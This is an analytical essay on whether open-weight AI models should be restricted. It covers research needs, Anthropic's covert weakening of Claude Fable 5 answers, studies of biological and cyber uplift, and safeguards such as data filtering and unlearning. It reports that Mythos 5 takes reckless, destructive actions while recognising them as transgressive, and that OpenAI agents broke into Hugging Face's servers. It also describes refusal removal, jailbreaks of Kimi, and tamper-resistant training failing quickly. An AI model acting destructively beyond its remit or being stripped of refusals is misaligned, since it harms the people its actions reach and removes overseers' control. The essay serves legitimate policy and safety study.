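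Repeatability is a demanding standard. A hospital can learn a lot about whether this year's chatbot gives dangerous advice from a test that nobody will be able to repeat in 2030. Open weights don't guarantee repeatable results, because hardware and software settings also affect a model's answers. The argument that research needs open weights is strongest for studies of a model's internal workings, which even a careful researcher can't see unless the company shows them.

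### The limits in Claude Fable 5

A closed provider, Anthropic, directly restricted AI research when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It added automatic filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier language models. If a request triggered any filter except the last, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Requests about frontier development got no notice. According to the original wording, which Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers worse by, for example, altering the prompt or steering the model's internal calculations.

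The limit applied to work such as building the systems for a model's first training run or designing AI chips. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026). In its *System Card* (2026), a safety document that accompanied the release, Anthropic said it set the limit because it was concerned about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

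Researchers protested within hours. Lambert called the policy "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By 11 June Anthropic had apologised and made the limit visible, openly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible filter, so making one robust takes time, whereas a hidden filter can be narrower and ready sooner (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Some accounts have confused the two research limits. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes the distillation filter as the hidden one, but Anthropic's original text lists distillation among the visible filters.

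Anthropic stopped keeping the restriction secret but did not lift it. Andrew Ng complained in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the company still withheld Fable 5's newest abilities from AI researchers, and he found the safety argument for this unconvincing. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on LessWrong, calls the original policy a serious mistake but defends Anthropic's right to stop others from using its product to build frontier models, even if the motive is partly commercial.

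The practical effect on most academics was probably small. Anthropic said the filters were narrow and should not affect the vast majority of AI research, and few university groups build the infrastructure for frontier training. But the hidden version could have damaged research more than its share of traffic suggests. Someone testing Fable's skill at designing training software would have measured the weakened answers and might have published them as the model's real ability. The system card disclosed the weakening, but a researcher could not tell which answers it had affected. Open weights would have prevented this credit assignment problem, because a company can't secretly weaken a copy on someone else's machine.

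### How much would a capability threshold take away?

Most scientific work with AI uses models far too weak to count as an extreme risk. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tracked 1,629 models through 522,248 papers that cited them, using a language model to separate papers that used or modified a model from those that only mentioned it. Since 2019, 78% of the models that scientists adopted had open weights. In 2024, nearly three-quarters of them had fewer than a billion parameters (weights), and vision models accounted for almost half of all use.

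A common rule of thumb shows how far such models are from the thresholds in the proposals:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments read in training

Training a model with a billion parameters on ten trillion word fragments would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was over 1,600 times higher.

Scientists also tend to use old models. Trišović and colleagues found that the models used averaged about three years old in linguistics and chemistry and six in physics. Since nobody can recall published weights, a ban on new open models would take years to affect most physics laboratories. Even in AI, important advances have come from research on models behind the frontier. In 2021, Stanford researchers introduced prefix-tuning, a lightweight alternative to ordinary fine-tuning, and demonstrated it on GPT-2 even though GPT-3 already existed. Their paper has more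 than 4,000 citations. A year later, university researchers used GPT-2 to show that a new and now widespread way of computing attention, the step in which a model relates the words of a text to each other, saved memory and time.

Recent counts show open weights becoming more important in research on language models. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of 21 million articles and found 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 that used a language model as a research tool or subject. Dunivin excluded papers that only mentioned a model or used one only to help with the writing. Among papers that used a single family of models, the share using an open-weight family reached 44.0% in the first half of 2026. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included at least one open-weight family. The GPT family's share of single-family papers fell from 80.9%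 in 2023 to 44.2% in 2026.

These figures measure use of open weights, whether or not the research needed them. Someone who sent questions to an open model on a rented server, for example, might have done the same study with a closed one. Miller and colleagues come closer to measuring need, because they kept only papers whose methods required the weights. About 67% of those papers fine-tuned a model, 27% examined its internals and 27% compressed it to run on cheaper hardware. Because they selected papers this way, we can't use their sample to estimate what share of all research needs weights. For comparison, they also looked at 137 papers that used closed models. Of these, 129 only sent prompts. The other eight fine-tuned a model through OpenAI's interface, and turned up only in a separate search for such cases.

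Many researchers who have a choice prefer closed models. *Understanding the LLM-ification of CHI* (2025) found that 84.98% of a sample of papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, studied some version of the closed GPT models. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) found that 76.8% of 177 papers from a major software-engineering conference between 2023 and 2025 used open models and 59.9% used closed ones. Some used both, and the number that used only closed models was rising. Researchers who already rely on closed models would lose little directly if open models fell behind, but they would lose a fallback if prices rose or a model disappeared.

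Without open weights, research on the dangers of strong models would suffer most. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the less restricted version of Fable 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. It bases this account partly on the model's internal activity, which indicates that Mythos 5 recognises these actions as transgressive while it carries them out. Outsiders who see only the model's answers can't check this. They could look for the same thing in a weaker open model, but a weaker model may not behave this way, and Michaelov and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal state changed abruptly during training. An open model as capable as Mythos 5 would allow an independent test. It might also be dangerous to publish, so the models most useful for this research are among those a capability threshold is meant to stop.

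Applied science could also suffer without open weights. Researchers at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open models on chemistry data, and one of the resulting models beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. A better starting model would probably allow better results. Trišović and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a journal impact factor 0.9 points higher and 1.2 times as many citations. They call this evidence only suggestive, and the statistical relationship is weak. Well-funded groups can afford large models and have other advantages in getting published, so model size may explain little of the difference.

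How much research would lose therefore depends on the form of the restriction. SB 1047's compute threshold would not have covered even Kimi K2.5. A capability limit at about the level of GPT-5.5, which Lambert expects, would keep future open models from researchers but leave them everything already published. Hawley's ban on Chinese technology would damage everyday research far more, because it would also cover small models. In 2026, Qwen, a mostly open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 22.0% of single-family papers and 62.1% of the others. Researchers at Chinese institutions, whom an American law wouldn't bind, account for much of this use. But Dunivin estimates that even among single-family papers with no observed link to China, 9.2% relied on a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% on another open-weight model, so Chinese models made up about a third of the open-weight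 use in that group.

### Would researchers avoid work that the law allows?

A law can deter people it exempts if they can't tell that they're exempt, or if their university's lawyers don't want to risk it. How likely this is depends on the law's wording. Under SB 1047, anyone could compare a project's cost with the bill's thresholds, which hardly any academic project comes near. The ENFORCE Act's test of foreseeable modification was harder to apply. A researcher who had fine-tuned a model to find software flaws would have struggled to know whether the test covered it.

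The governor vetoed SB 1047, so nobody can measure how much it would have deterred researchers. A proper test would compare what exempt researchers released before and after such a law took effect, ideally with a similar group in another state. Without that comparison, it is only a plausible guess that the law would have deterred people below its thresholds. If Meta had stopped publishing model weights, that would have hurt academics more directly, whatever they thought about their own liability.

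Statements by academics show how much they value open models, but they are not measurements. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. He counts academics among the groups whose interests shape the debate and doesn't dismiss the safety case for restrictions. He also asks who will pay to train open models. Volunteers can write free software in their spare time, but somebody has to buy the hardware and energy to train a large model. If companies stop paying, academics could lose access to new open models even without a legal ban.

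A company's terms can discourage research too. After the release of Fable 5, Lambert wrote that he could not trust the best available model to work in his own field, building models. He objected to hidden changes and welcomed their removal, but said that removing them did not fully restore the lost trust. One researcher's reaction is weak evidence of a wider effect, but it does show that restrictions meant for a company's competitors can also affect people who publish their work for everyone.

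### Can supervised access replace the weights?

Structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights, already exists in limited forms. OpenAI's fine-tuning interface, as Miller and colleagues describe it, accepted a file of up to 512 megabytes and let customers change a few settings. During training, customers could see a few measures of error and accuracy but nothing inside the model. Most of the studies in the sample that fine-tuned or examined open models needed more access than that. Companies have reasons to limit access, since deeper access could reveal trade secrets and help competitors copy the model.

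Under other arrangements, access depends on who the researcher is. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models without the training that teaches them to refuse harmful requests. In June 2026 it was also setting up a programme to give vetted biologists access to the Mythos 5 abilities that Fable 5 blocks. It is also technically possible to study a model's internals remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and a similar facility in Europe let researchers inspect widely used open-weight models without owning the hardware. A closed developer could build something comparable for its own models if it were willing to expose their internals.

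For research on the strongest models, this could be better than waiting for open weights. Researchers could study models that no developer intends to publish, including the one behind Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5, and the developer could cut off anyone who abused the access. But the company would choose the researchers, so it could turn down a critic or a potential competitor, and the Fable 5 episode shows that a company may regard some AI research as competition. Governments can also interfere, as the US did in June 2026 when it barred foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whatever their research. Having a public body select the researchers would reduce the conflict of interest, but its decisions would still be subject to government orders.

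A legal safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, that outside testers who act in good faith will not be sued or lose their accounts. Testers of closed models need this protection because checking whether a filter works means sending the requests it is meant to catch, which can look like an attack. With a safe harbour, a researcher could have probed the Fable 5 filters and reported the results without fear of a ban, but still could not have seen the withheld answers or the model's internals. A company's promise about accounts matters little to someone who already has the weights, because they have no account to lose, though a law might still protect them from liability for publishing what they found.

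Some uses of open weights have no substitute under either arrangement. A hospital may be unable to send patient records to the developer, and engineers can't test how a model runs on a phone without putting it on the phone. Supervised access also ends when the company retires the model, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment ten years later. They also can't pass on a model they have improved. Nvidia researchers cut a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion, found that it beat other models of its size on common tests, and published the weights. Under supervised access they could have described their method, but other researchers would have needed Mistral's permission to use the result.

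## How good is the evidence that open weights add extreme harm?

Restrictions on open weights would make some research harder, so the case for them depends on how much danger published models add. In biology, none of the best-known studies shows that AI makes a beginner much more likely to succeed, but they all tested models that are now old. In cybersecurity, government tests show that open models have become far better at attacks, though not yet good enough to make extreme harm likely.

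The most direct experiment would give one group of people an open-weight model with its refusals removed, give a similar group only the internet, and compare what they achieved. None of the four biology studies below did exactly that.

### Two early studies of biological attacks

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023) describes an event at MIT where 17 people, ranging from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, tried to find out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so it would probably not cause a pandemic today. Participants had one to three hours to question two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the ordinary one and one that other developers had trained to stop refusing. They were told to pose openly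 as terrorists and could search the web for papers that the models mentioned.

The ordinary version of Llama 2 almost always refused. The modified version nearly always tried to answer, and all but one of the participants found it much more helpful. Nobody got all the information needed to obtain the virus, though one person came very close. The models also invented references, which wasted a lot of time. Removing the refusals cost about $200, whereas training Llama 2 cost Meta roughly $5 million.

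This experiment measured the effect of a model's refusals. It had no group with only a search engine, so it can't show how much the modified model added to what people could already find online. Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that a model saves effort, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. That is plausible, but they still needed a group without a model to measure the effort saved. They also concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. They were right that models would improve, but a few hours of questions and answers can't show how much a better model would help someone in a laboratory.

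Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, did include an internet-only group. Their study for RAND, an American research organisation, had 12 teams of three people play attackers in four scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan. Experts then scored its biology and its practical side from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and the researchers combined the two scores:

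viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong on one side and weak on the other. One team scored 4.5 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and internet-only teams averaged 3.52. The gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference). None of these 12 teams produced a satisfactory plan. An extra team that was skilled at getting around refusals scored highest, but the researchers attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also did not go through the final round of judging, which had lowered the other teams' scores.

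The study compared eight teams with four, which was too few to rule out a moderate effect, and differences between the team members seemed to matter more than access to AI. Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating its findings as conclusive. The result is also hard to apply to open weights. Mouton and colleagues identify the models only as LLM A and LLM B, and LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. Someone with open weights could have removed those refusals, so the study may understate what a determined attacker could have got from a model at the time.

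### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, search the web and answer difficult biology questions. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models.

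The modified gpt-oss refused almost no requests. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. It generally outperformed other open models, but on most tests at least one of them already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release. The modified model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not significantly advance what the best models could do, and OpenAI released the model.

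This was a serious attempt to test what someone could do with the weights. In 2025, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. However, OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated how much more dangerous gpt-oss was by comparison.

But the test involved no human users and no comparison with internet search alone, so it measured a model's answers rather than what a person could do with them. Much of the reassurance also comes from the comparison with o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI used its own internal framework and made the decision without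 outside oversight. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, did help run some of the tests. In those, the modified model did about as well as o3 and was 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with web access.

Özcan and colleagues also point out that "no worse than existing models" is a standard that shifts as new models come out. Wallace and colleagues share this concern and warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one added little.

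### The laboratory trial

Besides planning an attack, someone has to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with this practical work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus, and staff gave participants goals but no instructions beyond safety training.

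Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to show that either group did better. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through each task before failing. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

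After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a tenfold increase looks very unlikely for these people and these models.

The trial was weaker than its size suggests because so few participants completed the tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the danger, predicting on average that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. This is a good reason to be careful with expert predictions of uplift, as well as with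 high scores on written biology tests.

Hong and colleagues did not test open-weight models, but their result is still relevant to them. The companies had switched off their safety filters for the trial, which made the models more like an open model whose safeguards someone has removed. The best open models have also overtaken the models of mid-2025. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US testing body CAISI judged that model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. A beginner can now probably download a better model than anyone in the trial had. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models gave beginners limited help, but much weaker evidence about the open models of late 2026.

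| Study | Did it test open weights? | Did it compare AI with the internet alone? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | Yes, Llama 2 with and without refusals | No | The modified model helped more, but nobody got all the information |
| Mouton and colleagues | Unclear, since they did not name the models | Yes | Plans were no better with AI |
| Wallace and colleagues | Yes, gpt-oss after hostile training | No, only with other models | Mostly below o3, slightly ahead of other open models |
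| Hong and colleagues | No, closed models with filters off | Yes | 5.2% succeeded with AI and 6.6% without |

### From laboratory skills to a pandemic

Even a large uplift for beginners would not lead directly to pandemics. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment, choose a dangerous agent, avoid the police and connect all the steps. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks recorded over 50 years, and the median death toll of the biological attacks was zero.

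That record is reassuring about past attackers, who lacked today's tools. If they failed mainly because they didn't know enough, AI could remove an obstacle that has protected the public. If the main obstacles were practical skill, money and secrecy, better information would help less. For beginners, the trial supports the second explanation. It provides little evidence about people with some training, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

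Demonstrations that a model will produce dangerous text are much weaker evidence. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, took a week to get the open-weight Kimi K2.6 to offer plans for biological attacks and recipes for chemical weapons. Mindgard manipulated the model through its instructions, a kind of attack that also works on closed models, and CBS doesn't say whether anyone checked that the recipes would work. The episode shows that Kimi's refusals were weak, but not that the model provided information people couldn't find in a library.

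The same article mentions a real case involving a closed model. Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned and reported the accounts. The same conversations on a private copy of an open model might have gone unnoticed, so a count of known cases will make closed models look worse, relative to open ones, than they are.

### How well open models attack computers

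Cyber skills are easier to test than biological ones, because a tester can have a model attack a copy of real software and see whether the attack works. Early tests often measured only knowledge. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, scored over 90% on multiple-choice questions about offensive cyber operations. Models at the time seem to have had this knowledge without being able to carry out attacks. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss and o3 in simulated networks in 2025, neither completed any exercise without hints, even after gpt-oss had been trained for hostile use.

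Much of that reassurance no longer holds. In November 2025, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones. By July 2026, it judged GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. AISI found a similar result on short problems. CAISI (2026) also reports that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

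The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together, shortly before Moonshot published its weights. They used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning a flaw into a working attack. At the highest level, the attacker can run any program on the target machine. Kimi K3 did not reach that level on any task, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026). Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2%, compared with 76.2% for the leading American models and 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

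Kimi K3 did better in AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. It started with access to the network, which had no active defenders, as in AISI's earlier tests. The result suggests that an open model can sometimes attack a small, badly protected network by itself. A power grid with a security team is a much harder target, and success against a practice network falls far short of causing the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that would count as extreme.

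These scores also understate the difference between open and closed models for an ordinary criminal. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. A closed model may refuse a criminal's requests, and the company that runs it may report or ban him, so an open model could be the best one available to him even if it is clearly second-best in tests. How much harm the open model adds depends on how reliably the closed companies' safeguards work, which these tests did not measure.

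### What is known about real attacks

Criminals want their own models. De Gregorio describes Xanthorox AI, a tool for offensive cyber operations that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and was built to run on private machines. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions of open-weight models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Many more models have only had their refusals removed. CBS News reported that a Hugging Face search for one common name for such models returned more than 8,000 results. Many people who download them presumably want fewer refusals for fiction, research or sex, so the number is better evidence of how easy the models are to find than of how many criminals use them.

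A product on sale is evidence of demand, but not of the damage it has done. Damage is hard to trace to a particular open model because, as De Gregorio notes, users can disable watermarks (hidden marks that identify a model's output) and run the model without leaving records with its developer. An investigator who finds a well-written phishing email may be unable to tell which model wrote it, or whether a model wrote it. The public record therefore probably misses many attacks that used open weights, so a short list of known cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

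In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which ran on closed models, broke into Hugging Face's servers. Keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, and rules on publication would not have either, because the model was already running inside the company that made it. But the incident shows that advanced models can attack real companies, so it would be unwise to publish a model with the same abilities on the assumption that those abilities only work in simulations.

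### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

The break-in also led to the best-known example of an open model helping a defender. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its work as an attempt to build an exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead. The case fits the July letter's argument that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

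The case shows a weakness of filters. To understand an attack, a defender often has to take apart the attacker's program and work out what it would do next, which looks much like writing an attack program. A filter that can't distinguish the two will block some defenders, who tend to obey the rules, while attackers look for a way around it. A company responding to a break-in may not have time to apply for special access.

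But a closed provider could also solve this problem by verifying security teams in advance and relaxing the filters for them. That would probably serve large companies better than small ones, which would still need an open model or outside help. Hugging Face also used its models to investigate a break-in that had already happened, so we can't tell from this case whether open models would have prevented it. The company has a reason to tell the story because its business depends on open models, but that doesn't mean we should doubt its account.

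Amodei disputes the letter's claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed "at least as likely." Neither the letter nor his reply settles the question, because the answer depends on details such as who finds a flaw first and how quickly people install the fix.

Defenders have some advantages in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles. An attacker who tries hundreds of times on a live system is likely to be noticed, although one who searches public code for flaws can fail in private. A company can openly test its own systems as often as it likes and fix the flaws it finds. Software makers can send a finished patch to millions of computers almost immediately. Hospitals, small firms and factories with old machines often install patches late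 or not at all, so they have the most to lose from a sudden rise in the number of capable attackers.

Open models help defenders far less in biology than in software, where a fix can be sent out as an update. Gopal and colleagues point out that variants of the COVID-19 virus spread around the world within weeks, whereas developing and distributing countermeasures took more than a year. Mouton and colleagues estimate the marginal cost of recreating a dangerous virus similar to smallpox at as little as $100,000 for a university laboratory, compared with more than $1 billion to develop a complex vaccine. An open model might help to design a vaccine in an afternoon, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions of patients.

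The Hugging Face case is a good argument for letting defenders use strong cyber models, but it has little bearing on models that could help someone make a virus. The better biological defences work before an attack. Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would hinder attackers whether they used an open model, a closed one or a textbook. If such screening were reliable and universal, publishing the same open model would be less dangerous.

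### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Much of the dispute would disappear if developers could build safeguards that nobody can remove. The most promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model.

In the best-known test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and others filtered texts related to biological threats out of a model's training data in several stages. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The resulting models resisted thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The tenfold improvement over later defences that Bengio and colleagues cite comes from this study. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, report that the filter also removed many harmless documents, and that the filtered model could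 still answer questions about biological threats when given the missing information, for example in a textbook or scientific paper.

That second limit is serious, because many models can now search the web. But human experts search better than beginners, so a model that knows nothing about viruses may also be worse at finding and using the right paper. Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. Such a test would show whether filtering still protects anyone when the model can search the web.

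Filtering doesn't always work even without a browser. For gpt-oss, OpenAI removed some harmful text and roughly halved certain biological data. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut the biological data this way, and found that the two performed about equally well in biology. OpenAI may have filtered too little or removed the wrong texts. Casper and colleagues conclude from studies of this kind that filtering works better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. They don't settle whether larger models, which learn more from each text, need stricter filters, or whether a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

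Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. A model has to know how attacks work to find and repair flaws, so a developer that removed all material about attacks would also make the model worse at defense and perhaps at programming. Biology has the same problem to a smaller degree, since vaccine researchers need to understand dangerous viruses but most users of a general chatbot don't need those details.

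### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also let the model learn everything and then try to make the dangerous parts hard to recover. In "unlearning", they train a finished model to lose a particular kind of knowledge. Some also simulate attacks during training so that hostile fine-tuning makes slow progress later. A few researchers have tried to teach models false information about dangerous procedures, so that even a model that complies with a request would give incorrect instructions.

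Defences against hostile training have performed poorly so far. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of such training. When other researchers attack them, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and many fail within dozens. Developers usually test their defences against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders can try different ones. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives model developers a commercial reason not to use them.

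Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack requiring thousands of training steps might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker would also need suitable training texts, which could be harder to obtain than the computer time, though nobody yet knows by how much. A safeguard of this kind might stop a curious teenager and delay a small group, but it would not stop the attacker with a million-dollar budget whom OpenAI imagined.

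With modular training, one training run could produce both a safer open model and a more capable closed one. The developer arranges the training so that knowledge from dangerous texts collects in a separate group of weights, then deletes that group before publication. It can keep the complete model for vetted researchers. If some of the dangerous knowledge leaks into the remaining weights, or the model can reconstruct it from ordinary biology, the published version will be less safe than it looks. As with filtering, someone could also train the open model on the missing material or supply it in a document.

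Developers could instead use split deployment, publishing most of a model but running a few of its layers on their own servers. They could then refuse service to anyone who abuses the model. Casper and colleagues suggest this mainly as a temporary stage before full release, because users can't run the whole model independently. Split deployment also slows the model down, since data has to travel back and forth for each step of an answer. If the hidden part is small, attackers can often reconstruct it.

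Developers also lack an agreed way to test these safeguards. The result of an attack depends on the training texts, the settings and the method, and a defence that survives one combination may fail against another. Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in all, and think it is not yet clear whether anyone can make a model resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. Seger and colleagues recommend hostile testing before release, which should therefore cover these safeguards too.

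## Are concerns about harm being dismissed?

Supporters of restrictions accuse defenders of open models of dismissing the danger of a catastrophe, and the defenders accuse them of dismissing the damage restrictions would do to research and competition. The more careful writers on each side acknowledge the other's main worry but tend to skip the part that is hardest for them to answer. Another complaint is that both sides argue about pandemics while people already use open image models to make sexual pictures of children and of adults who never consented. Both sides do give these images very little attention.

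### The argument from false alarms

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, many people feared that an open-weight model with the same skill at hacking would arrive before the world's networks were ready. Nathan Lambert replied that week, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, that two earlier waves of fear "came and went". People had called open-weight models extremely dangerous in 2019, when OpenAI withheld GPT-2, and again in 2023, when it released GPT-4.

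The GPT-2 warning was much milder than this summary suggests. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that the model had 1.5 billion parameters, usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage, and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing, so it published a much smaller version instead of the full model. It called this "an experiment" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also expected that some other researchers could reproduce the full model.

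In February 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 that was only 8% of the size of the full model, according to MIT Technology Review, and then released larger versions in steps. Cornell University researchers asked people how credible they found the text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for a version half its size. Another group showed that it could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. OpenAI released the full model that November and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat.

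OpenAI was therefore probably too cautious about GPT-2, and its caution delayed the full release by nine months. But it had not predicted a catastrophe, and in August 2019 it wrote that the problems of large models would grow over time. Criminals now use AI for scams and fraud, as Bengio and colleagues document. The episode is weak evidence that warnings about far stronger models are wrong.

The GPT-4 alarm is better evidence for Lambert's case. GPT-4 is closed, so the fear was about open models that would catch up with it. Open models have since well surpassed it, and nobody has traced a mass-casualty attack to one. Anyone who expected an open model of that level to cause a pandemic quickly was wrong. However, some of the best-known warnings of 2023, including those from Seger and colleagues and the Centre for the Governance of AI, were about later models. Those warnings can't be judged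 wrong until the models they describe have been public for some time.

### How much should three failed warnings reassure anyone?

Lambert lists two failed warnings. If there had been a third, the three could make the next warning look either less or more likely to be right, depending on how one thinks danger arises.

One way to do the sum is to assume that every warning has the same chance of being right, and that nobody knows what this chance is. Before any evidence comes in, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely (statisticians call this a uniform prior), so the chance that the first warning is right is 1/2. Each failure makes the low values more plausible. After n failures in a row:

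chance that the next warning is right = 1 / (n + 2)

Three failures cut the chance from 1/2 to 1/5.

Now assume instead that danger begins at one particular generation of models out of ten, and that each of the ten is equally likely to be the one. The chance that the first generation is dangerous is 1/10. Every safe generation removes one candidate, so after n safe ones:

chance that the next generation is dangerous = 1 / (10 − n)

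Three safe generations raise the chance from 1/10 to 1/7.

| Warnings that failed, or generations that proved safe | Next warning is right, if all warnings are equally reliable | Next generation is dangerous, if danger begins at one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| 9 | 1/11 | certain |

The equal-reliability sum is a reasonable way to judge people who keep giving the same warning on the same grounds. It suits AI models less well, because each generation can do things that the last one couldn't. But the other sum is flawed too, because it relies on the assumption that danger will arrive within ten generations. Suppose there is an even chance that none of the ten is dangerous. Three safe generations then raise the chance of danger from the next one only from 1/20 to 1/17, and lower the chance that any danger lies ahead from 1/2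 to 7/17, or about 41%. So it can be reasonable to become calmer about open models in general and slightly more nervous about the next release.

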